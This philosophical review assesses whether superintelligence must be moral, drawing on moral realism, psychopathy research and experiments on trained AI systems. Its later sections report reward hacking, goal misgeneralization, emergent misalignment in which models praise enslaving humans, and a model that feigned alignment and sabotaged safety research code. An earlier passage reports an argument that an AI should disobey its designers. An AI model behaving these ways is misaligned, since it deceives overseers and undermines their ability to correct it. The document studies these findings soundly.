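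A bigger problem is that predicting what people will do requires knowing their moral beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. An atheist can predict which of her neighbours will fast during Ramadan without believing that God commands it. A machine could likewise predict that people will resist being killed and call it wrong, while using "wrong" only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, to report what others judge to be wrong.

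Another proposal is that an AI could learn moral truths from its own experience. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports David Pearce's claim that "the pain-pleasure axis discloses the world's inbuilt metric of (dis)value", which implies that any advanced AI able to introspect on its own pain and pleasure would discover what is good and bad. Feeling pain seems a more direct way to learn that pain is bad than reading about it. But a superintelligence might not feel anything, in which case it would lack the kind of faculty Bostrom has in mind. Even if it did feel pain and learned that its own pain is bad, it might still not care about anyone else's.

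### The Kantian objection

Kantians will object that moral requirements are requirements of practical reason, so a fully rational agent that recognised one would be moved to comply. On this view, the paperclip maximiser's reasoning would be defective, even if it were very effective at making paperclips.

This Kantian view is a form of conditional internalism whose condition is full rationality, so it makes a superintelligence moral only if every superintelligence must be fully rational in the Kantian sense. Bostrom's definition of intelligence does not require this. A Kantian could answer that intelligence in Bostrom's sense brings full rationality with it, because an agent that can ask whether it has good reason to build a factory can also ask whether it has good reason to want paperclips. But the agent may answer the second question by working out whether wanting paperclips leads to more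 paperclips. Kantians consider this a failure of reason, but to threaten the orthogonality thesis they would have to show that an agent with this failing would also be bad at designing factories or outwitting people, and an account of what rationality requires of us doesn't show that.

Kant's ideas can also support a less optimistic conclusion. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, cites him among others for the point that recognising an obligation is different from being compelled to fulfil it. Free agents can break moral laws, though not physical ones, which is why they deserve praise for keeping moral laws and blame for breaking them. If a superintelligence were free in this sense, it could recognise that killing people was wrong and do it anyway.

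### Recent arguments from moral realism

Recent defenders of the realist argument tend to claim that a superintelligence would probably be moral, not that it would have to be. The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that a superintelligence is very likely to be moral because intelligence tends to cause true beliefs, including moral ones, and believing something to be wrong is a very good reason and motivator not to do it. This argument requires only that moral beliefs generally motivate, so it allows other motives to win sometimes. The post concedes that the argument does not refute the weaker claim that at least one possible design is a paperclip maximiser. But that claim is enough for Dung's conclusion that a superintelligence could have bad goals. Even if the post is right, it challenges only his further prediction about what a superintelligence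 would usually do.

It is also unclear whether "very likely" follows. One commenter points out that the premises describe tendencies, which may be weak, and that other factors may counteract them. Even if minds approach moral truth as their intelligence increases without limit, an AI just capable enough to disempower humanity could still be far from it. Another commenter distinguishes believing that an act is wrong according to an objectively privileged system from believing that the act is wrong, and distinguishes both from refusing to do it. Hare's amoralist could hold the first belief.

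Sekatskaya compares moral truths to mathematical ones. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who correctly prove a theorem all get the same result, so if moral truths are real in the same way, there is a "decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. The comparison helps with step 3 more than with step 4, because nobody expects a theorem to motivate the person who proves it. It is imperfect even for step 3, because there is no agreed way to check a moral theory as mathematicians check a proof, and a bad theory can still be consistent. She accepts that it is an open question how anyone would discover moral truths.

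Agreement about morality also would not make an AI obedient or ensure that it looked after people. Sekatskaya argues that an AI would have a moral duty to disobey its designers if it discovered that the values they had given it conflicted with objective morality. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that an AI following Kantian ethics would have a duty not to lie to people or kill them, but might not care whether they flourished. A powerful utilitarian AI might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that could experience more pleasure.

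## What studies of people and of trained AI systems show

Dung suggests that psychopaths might be real amoralists, people who understand morality and are unmoved by it. Railton, who argues for the opposite side, cites psychopaths' cognitive deficits as a sign that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. But someone whose moral understanding is damaged is a poor example of an amoralist.

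### Do psychopaths know right from wrong?

Psychopathy is a cluster of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. In a small study published in 1995, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths in custody were bad at telling moral rules from conventional ones. Most children can do this by the age of three. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. The psychopaths tended to treat every rule as binding, whatever anyone in authority said. Blair thought they were trying to look reformed to improve their chances of early release.

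Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed this incentive. They gave 109 prisoners a list of transgressions, told them half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick which ones. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse. The researchers concluded only that there isn't enough evidence to say psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

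In *Psychopaths and blame* (2013), the philosopher Neil Levy objects that Aharoni and colleagues' new version in effect asked prisoners what most people would think was wrong, whereas Blair had asked what the prisoners themselves thought. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers to the new version, as Levy would expect if the prisoners were working out how other people use moral words. Prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist also did somewhat worse.

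Levy's reading doesn't weaken Dung's argument. Intelligence helps psychopaths give the right answers to moral questions without making them good people, whether they know what is wrong or only what other people call wrong.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) base the conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, on a smaller sample. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. Each man answered 21 dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for example by flipping a switch, than with their own hands, and the groups did not differ significantly. The groups also gave similar answers to a questionnaire about the importance of keeping promises, not stealing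 and so on.

With only 14 psychopaths, though, the study could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the 11 dilemmas about personally harming one person to benefit others, the psychopaths approved of the harm 20–40% more often than the other groups. The questions were also worded "Would you", so they tested what participants would choose, not what they thought was right. This matters because *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, a study of 102 students, found a difference in choices but not in judgements.

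*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples totalling 4,376 participants and found a correlation of 0.14 between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22). A correlation of that size means psychopathy accounts for roughly 2% of the variation in people's answers. The estimate may be too high, since the correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Individual results also varied widely, from strongly positive to strongly negative. Larsen lists two other reviews with similar conclusions, and co-wrote one of them.

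Marshall and colleagues' standard for what counts as atypical is a problem. On the trolley-style dilemmas, they counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as a sign of deficit, but a utilitarian would consider it the correct answer. On tests of moral reasoning, which assess the reasons people give, the correlation was only 0.10 and not statistically significant.

People might push the man off the bridge because they want to save five lives or because they don't much mind killing one. Researchers can separate these motives by varying the dilemmas, so that killing sometimes does more harm than good and doing nothing sometimes breaks a moral norm. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of studies that do this, reports that people high in psychopathy are consistently less sensitive to moral norms. In several samples they were also less sensitive to consequences. So their willingness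 to push doesn't seem to come from an unusually strong concern for the greater good.

In *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, Song, Jones and colleagues combined 42 studies, with 7,463 participants, of how well people work out what others feel, want and believe. The interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness, were associated with greater impairment than the antisocial traits. This is roughly what Railton would predict, but the correlation doesn't show whether not caring about people makes someone worse at understanding them, or the other way round. People who don't care may just pay less attention.

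So psychopaths are not clear examples of amoralists. Their moral judgements seem to differ a little from other people's, and these studies mostly measure judgement rather than motivation. Cima and colleagues infer that psychopaths don't care partly from their crimes, but psychopaths also have poor impulse control, and someone who cares a little but can't stop himself is weak-willed, not amoral. Psychopaths also aren't especially clever. Cima and colleagues had IQ scores for seven of theirs, and the average was 82. Dung needs only one real amoralist to show that amoralists are possible. The averages in these studies can't rule out that one exists, but they don't identify one either.

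### Clever people and bad causes

Aaronson's example of the scientists who left Nazi Germany also leaves the cause unclear, since many of them had lost their jobs under a law of April 1933. To find out whether intelligence made people see through Nazism, we would have to compare people in similar circumstances who differed in intelligence. Leaving is also a poor measure of who objected, because Max Planck and Otto Hahn stayed but were not Nazis.

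Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark are clearer exceptions than Heisenberg. Both won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and both campaigned for Hitler and against "Jewish physics". They are enough to show that great intelligence doesn't guarantee decent goals in humans. Dung's example could still show a tendency, which is all he uses it for.

Many people find such a tendency plausible for machines too. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 353 people from the UK read about an AI or a man described as either very good or very bad at achieving goals. The instructions defined "intelligence" as only this ability, but participants still expected the more intelligent agent to understand morality better and to be more motivated to act morally. In another study, participants read about an agent whose intelligence suddenly increased, and their ratings of its morality rose more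 for the AI than for the man. But they did not think the smarter AI was less dangerous. These results are about what people believe, so they are not evidence that intelligent machines are moral, though they may help explain why the idea seems natural.

Evidence about humans is more useful for showing what is possible than what is likely. A single brilliant and thoroughly amoral human would prove that a mind can be both. But a correlation between intelligence and decency in humans might come from things machines don't share, such as growing up dependent on other people.

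### Dung's argument from reinforcement learning

Dung's positive argument is about how people build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. This procedure doesn't depend on what the score stands for. If programmers give a chess program a point for every loss instead of every win, it can become very good at losing.

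Dung argues that a version of the orthogonality thesis holds for today's AI. Engineers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, even one as simple as the score in a video game. If the reward function determines the system's final goal, and its skill at earning reward is its intelligence, then its goal and its intelligence are independent. Dung thinks the argument also applies to commercial language models, because companies train them with reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text.

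His best illustration is an agent that OpenAI described in 2016, which played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Human players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average. It had become very good at something pointless through reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't intend.

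It was also good at only one game. Müller and Cannon accept that this kind of narrow skill can serve any goal. Their disagreement with Dung is about general intelligence, and Dung admits that he doesn't know whether the argument extends to it, because it is an open question whether a wide variety of reward functions could train a system to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some could, broad ability would limit the goals a system can have.

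One such limit is that rewards can't be too sparse. A robot rewarded only for building a complete car will probably never build one by accident, so it will never get a reward to learn from. Scoring a system only on how many paperclips it makes might cause a similar problem, since it is hard to see how the system could learn physics, persuasion and military strategy that way.

This limit would weaken Dung's main claim only if the rewards that produce general intelligence also produced good goals. Rewards for proving theorems, writing working code and winning negotiations might produce a very capable system without requiring it to care about anyone. Engineers could also use many different rewards to make a system capable and then train it on another one, so it might not keep the goals it needed to become intelligent.

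Dung's other limit is about systems that don't learn from rewards. Some philosophers think that a system trained only to imitate examples can't have goals. If they are right, the argument doesn't apply to such a system, but the system wouldn't have good goals either.

### When the reward is not the goal

The weakest step in Dung's argument is the one from the reward function to the final goal. Langosco and colleagues tested it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play *CoinRun*, a game with obstacles between the player and a coin, and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully.

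On Dung's behavioural notion of a goal, the agent's goal was to reach the end of the level, although nobody had rewarded it for that. So the reward function alone does not determine the goal. The training levels also mattered, because the coin was always in the same place and the agent never had a reason to distinguish the coin from that place.

This undermines Dung's argument as he states it. If a system's goal can differ from its reward, then engineers' ability to train it on almost any reward doesn't show that it can have almost any goal. But the experiment supports his conclusion in another way, because the agent kept its skill and used it for something its designers hadn't rewarded. A superintelligence might therefore have a bad goal even if people rewarded it only for good behaviour.

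A defender of Railton could answer that, since an agent's goal can differ from what it was rewarded for, intelligence might change the goal for the better. That is possible, but nothing like it happened in *CoinRun*, where the agent learned to go right because that had always worked in training.

### Changing a model's values

Experiments on language models test the independence of values and ability more directly, because researchers can try to change how a capable model behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers. When the training examples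 said that the user wanted insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

Betley and colleagues left incoherent answers out of this count, so the 20% doesn't come from a model that had stopped working. Turner, Soligo and colleagues got a stronger result in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about medicine, money and extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, while 99% were coherent. A model can give coherent answers without being very capable, but the change in these models' values was clearly much larger than any decline in their basic competence.

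In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became willing to cooperate with malicious users and sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they repeated the training with instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour went away.

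Both versions of the model earned rewards by cheating but ended up with different values. This casts some doubt on Dung's premise that the reward function determines the goal, but it supports his conclusion, because the difference in values didn't come from a difference in skill.

These experiments also suggest that a model's values are not independent of each other. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o behave worse in ways unrelated to code, perhaps because it had learned from human writing that people who are harmful in one way are often harmful in others. So it may be hard to give a language model one bad trait without changing the rest of its character. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with this because it concerns whether values depend on intelligence, not whether they depend on each other.

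The experiments show that the abilities of present-day models don't prevent bad values. None of these models is a superintelligence, so a critic can still hold that much greater ability would prevent them.

### Do knowledge and values come together?

Myers and Everett cite studies in which more capable models agreed more with human moral intuitions, which is some evidence that they have better values. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to the work companies put into making their models safe, and say that capable models without such training don't show the same agreement. If they are right, the correlation is largely a result of how developers chose to train their most capable models, and it could disappear if developers stopped this training.

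In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable language models had more consistent preferences, a connection that is harder to explain in this way. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked how well a single ranking could explain the choices. For example, if more capable models preferred A to B and B to C, they were less likely to prefer C to A. But GPT-4o placed different values on human lives depending on which country the people came from, so capability may make a model's values more consistent without making them better.

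Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. His argument starts from the number of options any agent faces. A chess player with 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible games to consider, and the real world is far more complicated than chess. No computer could check every possibility, so an intelligent agent needs some way to ignore nearly all of them. Heylighen thinks that values do this for humans by directing our attention to what matters, and that language models learn these values along with facts when they learn to predict human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory won't suggest using people as raw material, because that isn't a plausible continuation of anything it has read.

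Chess is a problem for this argument. Chess programs beat every human without examining 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> games, because they have learned which positions are promising. They need a sense of what is relevant to winning, but they need no goal except winning. Heylighen uses "values" both for a sense of what is relevant and for a concern with what is good, and his argument shows only that intelligence needs the first. He replies that such shortcuts work only for particular kinds of problem, and that a general intelligence needs something broader. This may be true, but a broad sense of what is relevant to making paperclips would include a lot of knowledge about people without any concern for them.

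Heylighen is more convincing when he says that language models absorb human values from what they read. A model trained on billions of documents has picked up some of these values before anyone gives it a goal, so it is less like a paperclip maximiser than Dung's argument from reinforcement learning suggests. But human writing also contains villains, fraudsters and propaganda, and a model has to learn about them to predict it well. Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to bring out much nastier behaviour in a helpful assistant. Heylighen himself says that developers have to train models to refuse harmful requests and that users can sometimes get round this training, which would be hard to explain if good values simply came with knowledge.
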